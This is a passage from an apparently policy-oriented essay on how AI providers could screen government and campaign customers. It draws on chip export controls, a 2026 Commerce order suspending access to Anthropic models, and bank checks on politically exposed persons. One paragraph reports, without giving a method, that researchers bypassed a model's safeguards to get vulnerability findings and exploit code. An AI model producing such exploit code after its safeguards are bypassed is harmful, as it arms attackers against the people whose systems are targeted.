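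Next the distributor searches the lists for the buyer, its owners and its address, and asks whether the buyer works for the army. The buyer says it will rent the chips to online shops and game studios. But it has ordered more chips than its data centre can power, which is a red flag. When the distributor asks about this, the buyer produces a lease on a second building and a contract with the power company. If it had produced nothing, the distributor should not have gone ahead with the sale.

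The distributor then applies for the licence. Under the January rule in the Federal Register, total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers receive. The buyer must also run strict know-your-customer checks to prevent anyone on a restricted list from using the chips remotely. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or several other countries.

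After delivery, US officials may ask to visit the data centre and see whether the chips are there. In China they need the government's cooperation for this. If they can't confirm that a buyer is genuine, BIS can put it on a separate Unverified List, which makes further purchases harder.

An inspector can count the chips in a rack but can't see what somebody computed on them last month. The licence therefore requires the Shanghai company to screen its own customers, although BIS can't easily check how well it does so. A model provider that sells through a reseller faces the same problem.

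### The June 2026 order

Until 2026 the US government had used export controls on chips and other goods, but never to decide who could use a finished AI model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few partners in defensive cybersecurity Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

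Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Asking users for a passport would not have solved the problem that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that people also reach a model through API calls, internal company tools and automated agents. If a firm in Ohio had built Fable into software for reviewing contracts, Anthropic could have seen the firm's account but not the Danish lawyer using the software.

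Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. The government did not publish that evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether it had found something worse than what Anthropic described.

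On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable remained unavailable. The exemption moved the check from the individual to the organisation. A foreign engineer at an approved power company could use Mythos because officials had approved the employer, and Anthropic didn't have to check anyone's nationality. An AI provider's screening of ministries would work in much the same way.

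Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so. In August, five senators asked the administration to explain its standards and how a company could challenge a restriction. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with such controls.

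### Whether using a model is an export

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other ground is the military-intelligence rule, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries.

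Neither ground clearly covers what Lutnick did. The military-intelligence rule is tied to specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country, whether or not they had any link to intelligence work. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement this broad. BIS had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

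The wider dispute is over whether anything leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model. The user sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay where they are. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as the user receives no source code or controlled technology. Officials could reply that a spy who gets working attack code from a model has received what he wanted, regardless of who holds the weights. Along these lines, Mayer Brown suggests reading the order narrowly, as a response to the offensive outputs of these particular models rather than a claim over AI models in general.

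Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds litigation software, sued the US government on 23 June. The company said that Fable was integral to its platform and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion has employees in Canada who lost access. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. The government lifted the order a week later. The court does not appear to have ruled, and it may decide that the case is now moot, although Legion could argue otherwise because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

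Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who reach controlled items over a network. The bill passed the House in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the bill tracker The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it seems to have stayed. The sponsors of the Senate version say that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power it claimed. It is fairly good evidence, though legislators sometimes codify a power that an agency already has. Even if the bill passes, a court might still have to decide whether a model is a controlled item.

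BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips does not settle the dispute. Its licence requirement still applies to hardware that crosses a border or changes hands. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the agency's old position on remote access without overturning it. The rule also deleted the January 2025 control category for AI model weights, which BIS had already said it would not enforce.

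As of early December 2026, nobody needs an export licence just to let a foreigner use Fable. But BIS has not given up its claim. A presidential order of June 2026 invites AI companies to show new models to the government before release, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't.

### What a provider can reuse

Providers can borrow the question about the end user almost unchanged. A provider should ask which unit of the interior ministry will use the model and whether contractors or other agencies will share the account. The military end-user rule also shows how to define a group of customers by what they do. The category "national police and intelligence agencies" still covers a secret police force after it changes its name, whereas a list of names would have to be updated.

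Providers can also ask, as exporters do, what the customer will use the product for, and rely on red flags to limit how often they need to investigate further. A town council that wants help with parking appeals can state its purpose in a sentence, and the provider can accept that. If a passport office asks for a system that matches faces in footage of protests, the product doesn't fit the office's work, and the provider should ask why it wants one. A software contractor that won't name the agency behind its order resembles an export buyer who gives a freight company's address as the final destination.

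Some red flags work badly on governments. An intelligence service will often refuse to explain what it wants a model for, and it may have good reasons. If the provider treats every refusal as suspicious, it will flag intelligence services without learning which ones are abusive. It could instead ask about things the service can discuss openly, such as the law it works under and who inspects it.

The warning against self-blinding is awkward for AI providers because many customers want zero data retention for ordinary reasons of confidentiality, and a provider that agrees is not necessarily avoiding bad news. But a provider could also offer zero retention to a police force because its managers would prefer not to know what the force does. BIS would not accept that reason from a laser exporter. No export rule stops an AI provider from doing this, so the provider would have to write the standard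 into its own procedures.

Varying scrutiny by item is also useful. Export controls place few restrictions on office laptops and concentrate on goods that are hard to get elsewhere and dangerous in the wrong hands. A provider could likewise reserve its slowest checks for models with unusual abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and let most public bodies buy a general-purpose model after answering a few questions.

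A model provider usually has no shipment to hold back. It can cut off a model that runs on its own computers at any time, so an early mistake is less serious for it than for an exporter, but no delivery prompts another review when a customer's activities change. The November chip rule addresses a similar problem. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also applies when chips already abroad change from a permitted use to a restricted one, even if whoever then holds them took no part in the original sale. A provider could likewise require a new review whenever an agency starts using the model for a new purpose, though it would still have to find out about the change.

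Public lists help only a little. A provider can check foreign customers against the Entity List, and American companies have to follow it where it applies. But the list reflects US foreign policy, including trade bargains like the one that suspended the ownership rule, so it doesn't measure how governments treat their citizens. Nobody publishes an equivalent list of agencies that providers should refuse because they have abused AI. A provider that published its own would be publicly accusing governments with far less evidence than a state can gather. If it kept the list private, an agency it had wrongly included might never learn why its application failed.

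The lack of a licensing authority is a bigger gap. An exporter that can't resolve a red flag can ask BIS, and a licence gives it legal cover to go ahead. A provider with doubts about a foreign police force normally has to decide for itself, and it has a commercial interest in saying yes. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). But the bill deals with foreign adversaries' access to computing power, and a provider that filed a report would still have to decide for itself whether to sell.

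Without a licensing authority, a provider could copy how one works. Several US departments review a licence application because each sees different risks. A provider could require agreement from legal, security and human rights staff who don't earn commission on the contract. The June order shows what can happen without such a review. Whatever the merits of Lutnick's worry, the letter bypassed the other departments, gave a company about 90 minutes to comply, and cut off hundreds of millions of people.

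It also shows why a provider should sort its customers before it needs to. Anthropic had to treat everyone alike because it couldn't tell one group of users from another. A provider that already knows which accounts belong to foreign intelligence services, or to resellers that might serve them, can at least cut those off first. That might not satisfy a government that has demanded a check on every foreigner.

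### The home government and domestic campaigns

States use export controls to keep dangerous goods from foreigners they distrust. The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether an American company can sell equipment to the Xinjiang police, but it has no part in the sale of the same equipment to a Texas police department, because nothing is being exported. An American AI provider that copied this system unchanged would therefore screen a Danish tax office but not the FBI.

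Export controls would not cover the police and army of a US leader attempting an executive coup, because both would be domestic buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answers to the president, so it could hardly act as an independent check on the president's use of AI.

Export controls can give the home government leverage over the company that is supposed to screen it. Anthropic had already refused the Pentagon certain uses of Claude when Lutnick's letter arrived, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. Public evidence doesn't settle whether it was. But providers now know that officials can take their best product off the market in an evening, and that may influence whether they turn down their own government, even if nobody makes a threat.

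Providers can borrow almost nothing from export controls when screening domestic campaigns. A Senate campaign in Ohio is an American customer buying an American service for domestic use. The June order could have affected it only incidentally, for example by barring a Canadian volunteer from using Fable to draft leaflets. The Entity List and the military rules would not help a provider determine whether the campaign is genuine, who controls its account, or whether its opponent is getting the same terms.

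## What can be borrowed from anti-money-laundering checks on officials

Anti-money-laundering rules cover domestic officials, whereas export controls do not cover an AI provider's own government. A bank in London has to look harder at the accounts of both British ministers and foreign generals, but it should not refuse them just for holding office. Banks have checked foreign officials this way for about twenty years, so there is some evidence on how well it works.

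### How banks check office-holders

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for anti-money-laundering checks, and governments write it into national law. The standard's main principle is the risk-based approach, under which a bank judges how likely each customer is to launder money and scrutinizes the riskier ones more. A pensioner opening a savings account gets an ordinary identity check, while a shell company, which exists only on paper and can hide its owner, should get a much closer look.

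FATF has a separate rule for office-holders, Recommendation 12, and its *Politically Exposed Persons (Recommendations 12 and 22)* (2013) explains how to apply it. A politically exposed person (PEP) is someone who holds or has held a prominent public function, such as a head of state, senior politician, judge, general, state-owned company executive or important party official. Junior and middle-ranking officials don't count, though banks should watch for any who act as a front for somebody senior. The *PEP Guidance* that the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, wrote for the industry gives the purpose of the checks as detecting "grand corruption". For example, a bank should notice if a minister deposits a bribe taken for a mining licence.

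FATF covered only foreign officials when it introduced the requirement in 2003, and added domestic ones in 2012. Banks must treat every foreign PEP as high risk. They assess a domestic PEP's risk first, and may treat a low-risk one like any other customer. The rules differ partly because a bank in Zurich may not know what a deputy energy minister on another continent earns, and partly because corrupt officials tend to hide their money abroad. But FATF warns banks not to assume that domestic officials are always lower risk, especially in a country with a known corruption problem.

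Suppose a deputy minister wants to deposit $2 million in Zurich. The bank has to find out whether she is a politically exposed person (PEP), and it can't rely on her answer alone, because she may lie or not know the definition. It can also search the news, public registers and commercial databases of officials, although elections and reshuffles quickly put the databases out of date. If she is a PEP, a senior manager has to approve the account.

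The bank must also take reasonable steps to establish the source of her wealth (how she came by everything she owns) and the source of the funds (where this $2 million came from). If she says she sold a house, the bank can look for the sale in a land register and compare it with any declaration of assets she had to file. FATF warns bankers not to treat a large balance as normal just because they expect officials in certain countries to have illicit income. They should compare the balance with what she can reasonably explain, rather than with what someone in her position might be expected to have.

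Once an official's account is open, the bank monitors it more closely than usual. If the bank suspects a crime, it files a report with the country's financial intelligence unit, the public office that collects such reports. The extra checks also apply to the official's family and close associates. FATF gives the example of an official's infant son, whose account a bank should treat like his parent's.

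FATF sets no date on which the checks end after an official leaves office. The bank should consider how much influence the person still has and whether, for instance, a former minister still deals informally with the matters they handled in office. FATF says that turning someone away simply for being a politically exposed person (PEP) is "contrary to the letter and spirit" of the rule.

### British and American practice

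Since January 2024, British law has told banks to presume that a domestic politically exposed person (PEP) carries less risk than a foreign one, and to check domestic PEPs less intrusively unless they find another reason for concern. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, also keeps the group small. The FCA's *The treatment of politically exposed persons for anti-money laundering purposes* (2025) excludes UK local government, every judge below the Supreme Court and all civil servants except the one or two most senior in each department. An opposition member of parliament counts as a PEP but may pose a lower risk because she has no executive power. British PEPs who leave office stay under extra checks for at least 12 months, but their family members normally become ordinary customers again immediately.

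US law requires less, demanding enhanced scrutiny only of senior foreign political figures who hold private banking accounts, which have a minimum deposit of $1 million. In August 2020 the federal bank regulators and the Treasury's financial crime bureau said in a joint statement that, outside private banking, a bank need not take any special step just because a customer is a foreign politically exposed person (PEP). They also said they do not use the term PEP for American officials. A US senator therefore has no special status at her bank in Ohio, though she would be a foreign PEP at a bank in London.

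Neither country's rules single out candidates who have never held office, so the rules offer little help with screening campaigns. A provider that copied the British version would check an incumbent's campaign more closely than a challenger's.

### Whether banks tell risky customers apart

In their first experiment on how firms respond to customers who differ in risk, described in *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman used aliases to ask for help forming a company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 shell-company providers in 182 countries. International rules required the firms to collect identity documents, but nearly half did not, according to BYU News' *No ID needed to form shell company, study finds*. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that offering to pay extra made firms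 less likely to follow the rules. Firms replied less often to customers who looked like a corruption risk, but they also followed the rules less often with those customers. Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

The second experiment tested banks. The researchers set up 12 real companies in places that regulators' manuals associate with different risks. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh stood for corruption, Pakistan for terrorist financing, and the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles for secrecy. Companies in Australia and New Zealand served as the comparison. The researchers emailed about 5,000 banks three times each, at least three months apart, along with about 7,000 intermediaries that help companies open accounts. Each email asked to open an account and asked which documents the bank would need. The companies' stated turnover ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, because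 a bank might take more risk for a richer client.

*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all, and did not respond to the amount of money on offer. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to react strongly to risk. Signs of terrorist financing did lead more banks to refuse or not reply, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). But banks that noticed a risk tended to accept or reject the company outright instead of investigating further. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the company's real owner.

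The researchers think routine is the most likely explanation. A large bank writes manuals and checklists so that thousands of employees will treat customers consistently, and the employees then give everyone the standard reply. Under the risk-based approach, however, employees are supposed to judge each customer separately.

The experiment covers only a bank's first reply to a stranger's email. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021) reports that about 75 percent of banks did not answer a harmless question in a trial run, so the findings depend heavily on the minority that do answer. Ignoring unknown shell companies may be a low-effort form of screening. A bank that offered an account by email might also have refused it after seeing the paperwork. None of the 12 companies had an office-holder behind it, so the experiment tests the risk-based approach in general and not the PEP rule.

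*A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (2020), by the same researchers, describes a 2011 inspection that supports their doubts. Britain's regulator at the time found that more than half of the banks it surveyed had not done the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some explained that the customer was "very nice" or came from a respectable family. At a third of the banks, staff had not established who really owned corporate accounts, even where the risk of money laundering was very high.

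The effect of the whole system is harder to measure. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol compared the criminal money that authorities recover with estimates of how much crime generates. He concluded that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times as much as authorities recover. But estimates of criminal income are rough guesses, and counting only recovered money leaves out any crime that the rules deter. In *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018), Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argue that governments haven't gathered the data needed for a proper evaluation. Pol's figure is good evidence that authorities recover very little money, but it can't show how much more corruption there would be if banks didn't run these checks.

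### Refusing too many customers

Banks can also exclude too many customers. A fine for serving one money launderer can exceed the profit from many honest customers, so a bank may drop a whole category of customers, a practice known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to their families.

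British politicians complained that banks were treating them in a similar way, and in 2023 Parliament ordered the FCA to investigate. *The treatment of Politically Exposed Persons* (FCA, 2024) reports the findings. The FCA wrote to more than 1,000 British PEPs and received 65 replies, mostly from parliamentarians. It also collected data from 36 financial firms and studied the policies of 15, which held about 60 percent of the market for main personal current accounts. It read 40 customer files from five of those 15.

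Seven of the 15 firms used definitions that were too wide. One counted executives of international sports organisations as PEPs, and another treated party candidates and union representatives as close associates of politicians. Five did not properly review whether people should still count as PEPs after leaving office, and two of those would never stop treating a former head of government as one. But the files showed fewer excessive demands for information than the complaints had suggested. In the clearest case of such demands, a firm that already knew enough about a long-standing customer's wealth and salary contacted the customer several times and then the customer's employer.

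All 15 firms said they would not turn away a British politically exposed person (PEP) merely for being one. Together they had 8,234 such customers, and the number they rejected or dropped in the year to June 2023 was equivalent to about 0.7 percent of that total. The firms attributed every case to concerns about financial crime, but they included people who had failed to provide information in that category. A politician who gave up on an intrusive questionnaire would therefore have been counted. The sample was also not representative. In the wider group of 36, a few firms were taking on no PEPs while they repaired their money-laundering controls.

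The best-known British case became public in the summer of 2023, after Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, decided to close the accounts of Nigel Farage, who had led the campaign for Brexit through two political parties. Farage used data protection law to obtain the bank's internal papers, which showed that a committee had discussed his political views and the risk to the bank's reputation, as well as the commercial value of his accounts. NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, resigned after admitting that she had been the source of an inaccurate BBC report about the closure. A law firm hired by NatWest later concluded that the decision had been lawful and mainly commercial. By then it was hard to persuade anyone who had read the papers of this, because the committee had considered Farage's opinions together with its other reasons.

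President Trump, who had accused large banks of refusing his business, signed a US executive order on "fair banking" on 7 August 2025. It directs regulators to stop using reputation risk, identify banks that have unlawfully denied people accounts and take remedial action, according to Berger, Huber and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins. A month later, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "politicized or unlawful debanking". Such conduct may now count against a bank that wants to open branches or merge, according to Woods Rogers' *"Fair Banking" Executive Order Directs Federal Regulators to Address Debanking* (2025).

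In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, finished a joint rule that ends their use of reputation risk as a separate ground for criticising a bank. The agencies also may not encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views (OCC, 2026). The regulators admitted that they had never specified which customers posed a reputation risk. As a result, supervision had sometimes "reflected individual perspectives of agency staff", according to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026). The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule*, 2026). In June all three agencies removed reputation risk from their joint documents, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

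The April rule restrains regulators and leaves banks free to close accounts for their own reasons. But the OCC is still examining complaints against the largest national banks, and a bank that hopes to merge has good reason to keep a controversial politician as a customer. This scrutiny may protect people from being punished for their opinions, but it also lets officials put pressure on a bank for turning away their political allies. FATF warned in 2013 that banks might face retribution for refusing or reporting a PEP.

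### Stolen money and lawful powers

A PEP check can work because stolen money leaves a gap between what officials earn and what they own, and a bank can look for that gap. An AI provider has no such gap to look for in a ministry, because the ministry's money comes from the state budget. The provider's worry is that the ministry will misuse powers it really has. For example, it could use the model to list the president's critics, which might cost very little and break no law.

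Asking about a customer's source of authority is the nearest equivalent to asking about an official's source of wealth. If a police unit wants a model to search phone records, the provider can ask which law lets the unit hold them. A unit that names a road safety law has not justified holding the records, much like a minister who can't say how she paid for a house. But even a truthful answer gives little reassurance where the law itself is permissive.

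An AI provider can check where a campaign's money comes from almost as a bank does, by asking who is paying for the account and comparing the answer with the campaign's published financial reports, where the law requires them. This could expose a consultant working for an undisclosed client, but it would not show what the campaign will do with the model.

Rank is also a worse guide for an AI provider than for a bank. Banks focus on senior officials because those officials can steal on a large scale. With AI, a middle-ranking analyst who can search every citizen's tax records may be able to do more harm than an ambassador, but the PEP rule would cover only the ambassador. A provider therefore needs to base heightened screening on the powers of the unit that will use the model, and to exempt a minister who uses a personal account for private tasks such as planning a holiday.

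The distinction between foreign and domestic officials also transfers poorly to AI providers. Britain is lenient towards its own PEPs partly because it trusts its institutions to catch wrongdoing. The FCA's guidance lists features of countries whose officials pose less risk, including fair elections, a free press, independent courts, strong public audit and legal protection for whistleblowers. Human rights abuses and weak institutions indicate higher risk. An AI provider could apply those tests to every country, including its own, instead of asking whether the customer is foreign. The tests suit this purpose quite well because the same institutions would have to expose a secret surveillance programme. But a country can keep its good reputation for some time after an executive coup.

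### What AI providers lack

A bank that asks a minister intrusive questions can show her the law that requires it to ask. If it asks too much, a regulator can tell it to stop, as the FCA did with several of the firms it reviewed. In Britain, a PEP unhappy with the bank's response to a complaint can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service (FCA 2024). An AI provider has no statute to cite, no regulator to correct its definitions, and no official guidance about any of its government customers. FATF warns that where governments give no guidance on who counts as a PEP, banks' decisions may follow the "political preferences or business interests of senior management".

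Banks can also report suspicious customers to the authorities, and BlueDot Impact suggests that AI companies could likewise flag suspicious activity to law enforcement. That would work for a criminal gang, but if the suspicious customer is the national police, the report would go to the customer or its colleagues. Some countries also let banks warn one another about customers they have dropped, so that those customers can't simply move to another bank. AI providers that tried this could run into the antitrust problem that Egan and Heim raised for cloud companies.

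The penalties also differ. Banks fear fines for accepting the wrong customer, so they tend to refuse people. An AI provider will probably be too lenient with large agencies, because it will rarely be fined for selling to an abusive police force and the contract may be worth a great deal. After the Pentagon dispute, it also has reason to fear what a government might do if it refuses. The same screening programme could be too strict with small campaigns. If a minor party's campaign pays $200 a month, a few hours of checking could cost more than the account earns, and refusal becomes the easy choice, as it did for banks with money-transfer firms.

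### The practices that survive

Graded checks are worth copying, and a later section explains how to sort AI customers into tiers. But these checks can fail, as in the bank experiment, where staff who noticed a risk tended to accept or refuse the application without asking anything more. A provider can require its reviewers to ask specific further questions after a high-risk rating, and to give the customer a chance to answer them before refusing an ordinary application. It will also have far fewer ministries to assess than a bank has companies, so experienced people can read each file. The provider could test its grading by repeating the experiment on its own reviewers, sending them applications from invented agencies and checking whether the riskier ones get more questions.

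AI providers could adopt, with little change, FATF's ban on refusing people because of their status. They could treat public power as a reason to ask more questions but never as a sufficient reason to refuse a customer. FATF also prefers lists of public positions to lists of officials' names, which is another reason to define government customers by what they do, as the US export rule on military end users does.

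The British approval rules are useful because they require a firm to record who is responsible for approving PEPs. Those people need both knowledge of the risk and the authority to act on it, though someone less senior can approve a low-risk case. The officer in charge of money-laundering controls stays out of individual approvals to be able to judge the process as a whole. Even so, six of the 40 files that the FCA read had missing or faulty sign-off. A provider could avoid many of these failures by using software that keeps a high-risk account from opening until a named person has approved it.

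Most of the firms in the FCA's review reassessed high-risk PEPs every year and others every two or three years. A provider could review government customers on a similar timetable, and also when something important changes, such as the law on surveillance. Access would normally continue during the review, so that a defence ministry doesn't lose service in a crisis because it returned a questionnaire late. Screening of campaigns needs an end date more than a timetable, so that a campaign that lost in November isn't still answering a provider's questions two years later, as some former British officials were with their banks.

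Written reasons matter most when a decision goes against the customer. One firm in the FCA's review used a template to tell customers "we won't be able to tell you why your account(s) has been closed". Banks can sometimes justify withholding reasons, because warning a customer about a money-laundering investigation can be a crime. AI providers are usually free to explain their decisions, so they can tell a ministry which concern remains and what evidence would resolve it. They can also have someone who didn't make the decision hear the appeal.

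Providers should take the same care with their internal records. FATF tells supervisors to make sure that banks assess the risk to their reputation separately from the risk that a customer will use them for crime. Coutts' committee discussed Farage's reputation, politics and profitability in one set of papers. A provider that declines a campaign should record which stated rule the campaign would break and the evidence for that, in a file that would look fair if the candidate published it.

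## Sorting government customers by risk

A British bank can look up which offices make someone a politically exposed person, but AI providers have no official list of public bodies that need closer screening, so each company has to draw up its own. So far, providers have mostly sorted customers by the country that controls them and the model they want. A reviewer can apply both tests quickly, but neither separates a public library from a secret police force in the same country.

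### Limits by country and owner

Anthropic refuses to serve certain countries, including China. Companies from those countries got around the ban through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), so in September 2025 Anthropic barred the subsidiaries too. The rule applies to any firm, wherever it operates, if companies in an unsupported region own more than 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* calls this a first for a major US AI company.

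Anthropic justified the rule by saying that authoritarian states can legally compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The rule therefore addresses what a foreign state might obtain through a company, and barely covers how a state treats its own population. A shipping firm in Singapore with a 60 percent Chinese owner loses access to Claude even though it has no police powers, while the interior ministry of a supported country keeps its access however it treats journalists.

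### Programmes that give governments more

Most of what AI companies have designed specifically for governments gives them extra benefits. OpenAI offers US public bodies advance notice of what it plans to release and, on a limited basis, custom models for national security. In September 2026 it agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to waive its licence fee and halve the price of usage. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* extends the offer to state, local and tribal governments, so a sheriff's office and a library can get the same discount.

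Access to restricted models does involve vetting. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets verified defenders use hacking-related abilities that the ordinary product withholds. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. At the first, the default model refuses to write code that exploits a published software flaw and suggests safer ways to check for the flaw. At the second, a verified defender can get the code to test whether a repair has worked. At the third, a more permissive model will also run the attack against a live system in an authorised test. Checks on the customer become stricter at each level, and users of the most permissive models need logins that resist phishing.

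OpenAI did not initially offer the programme's April 2026 model to US agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A week after launch, it demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) cites a source who said government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial ones. OpenAI then promised to extend the programme to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. By September, it was subsidising access for local governments and water systems as part of a $1 billion initiative described in Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

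Vetting governments and companies equally is fair to companies, but it doesn't address the particular danger that states pose. OpenAI says it wants to know who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An intelligence service that plans to break into a dissident's phone might answer all three questions satisfactorily, because its own government authorises the work. OpenAI's filters and monitoring might still catch the attack.

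Some restricted models go to governments but not to the general public. In May 2026, OpenAI opened a biology model to vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). It also let the American and British government institutes that test AI evaluate its cyber model. In June, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, at the administration's request, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI said that this shouldn't become the long-term default.

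Of these arrangements, only the country limits exclude any government, and none of the published checks is stricter for a public body because it can detain people. Anthropic came closest in 2024, when it relaxed parts of its usage policy for what it called "carefully selected government agencies". The announcement didn't explain how those agencies were chosen.

### The State Department's checklist

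The nearest ready-made checklist is guidance that the US State Department published on 30 September 2020 for American companies that sell products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments, or to private customers close to them. According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *US State Department issues human rights compliance guidance for exporters* (2020), the guidance covers any product, including data analytics, that someone could use to monitor people or collect sensitive data about them, even if the maker never intended that. A language model that can summarise ten thousand intercepted messages fits this description well.

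Four of the guidance's eight parts help a company judge the sale by examining the harm the product could do, the agency's record, the country's laws, and everyone involved in the deal. The other four cover reducing the risk through changes to the product, contract terms, checks after the sale, and public reporting. The guidance also lists red flags, though one red flag needn't end a deal. The company should consider how severe the abuse could be, how much leverage it has over the customer, and whether pulling out would itself harm people's rights.

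This guidance never had the force of law. The department called it voluntary in an extract reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN guiding principles* (2020). There seems to be no public notice withdrawing it, and BIS's *Human Rights FAQs* (2023) still referred exporters to it.

The guidance suggests that companies read the department's annual country reports on human rights and consider contacting the department about an agency's record, but the department has since dismantled much of what made this advice usable. In 2025 it eliminated its business and human rights team, including staff who worked on this kind of due diligence (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Business and human rights in the United States*). It also narrowed the country reports, which had generally grown broader over the years (Congressional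 Research Service, 2025). Its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 has no general goal of promoting democracy and human rights (Congressional Research Service, *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy*). A provider can still use the guidance's questions, for its own government as well as foreign ones, but it will have to find most of the answers elsewhere.

### Placing a public body in a tier

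Suppose a software company applies for API access to build a case-management tool for "a public-sector client". The reviewer first needs to know who the client is. The State Department treats it as a red flag if the stated end user is probably not the only one, so the reviewer asks which unit will use the tool, whether other agencies will share it, and whether the client will pass the work on to another contractor. The software company names the border police, part of an interior ministry. The provider can ask the ministry to confirm this in writing, since a contractor might name a harmless department to get through screening faster.

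A reviewer next needs to know what the tool will be used for. Border police answer letters about lost luggage and also decide whom to detain. If the tool will only sort the letters, the reviewer can assess it as office software, provided the account is separate from the ministry's other accounts. Under the guidance, companies should likewise focus on the specific entity within a government. Microsoft did this when it cut off one Israeli intelligence unit but kept the rest of the military as a customer.

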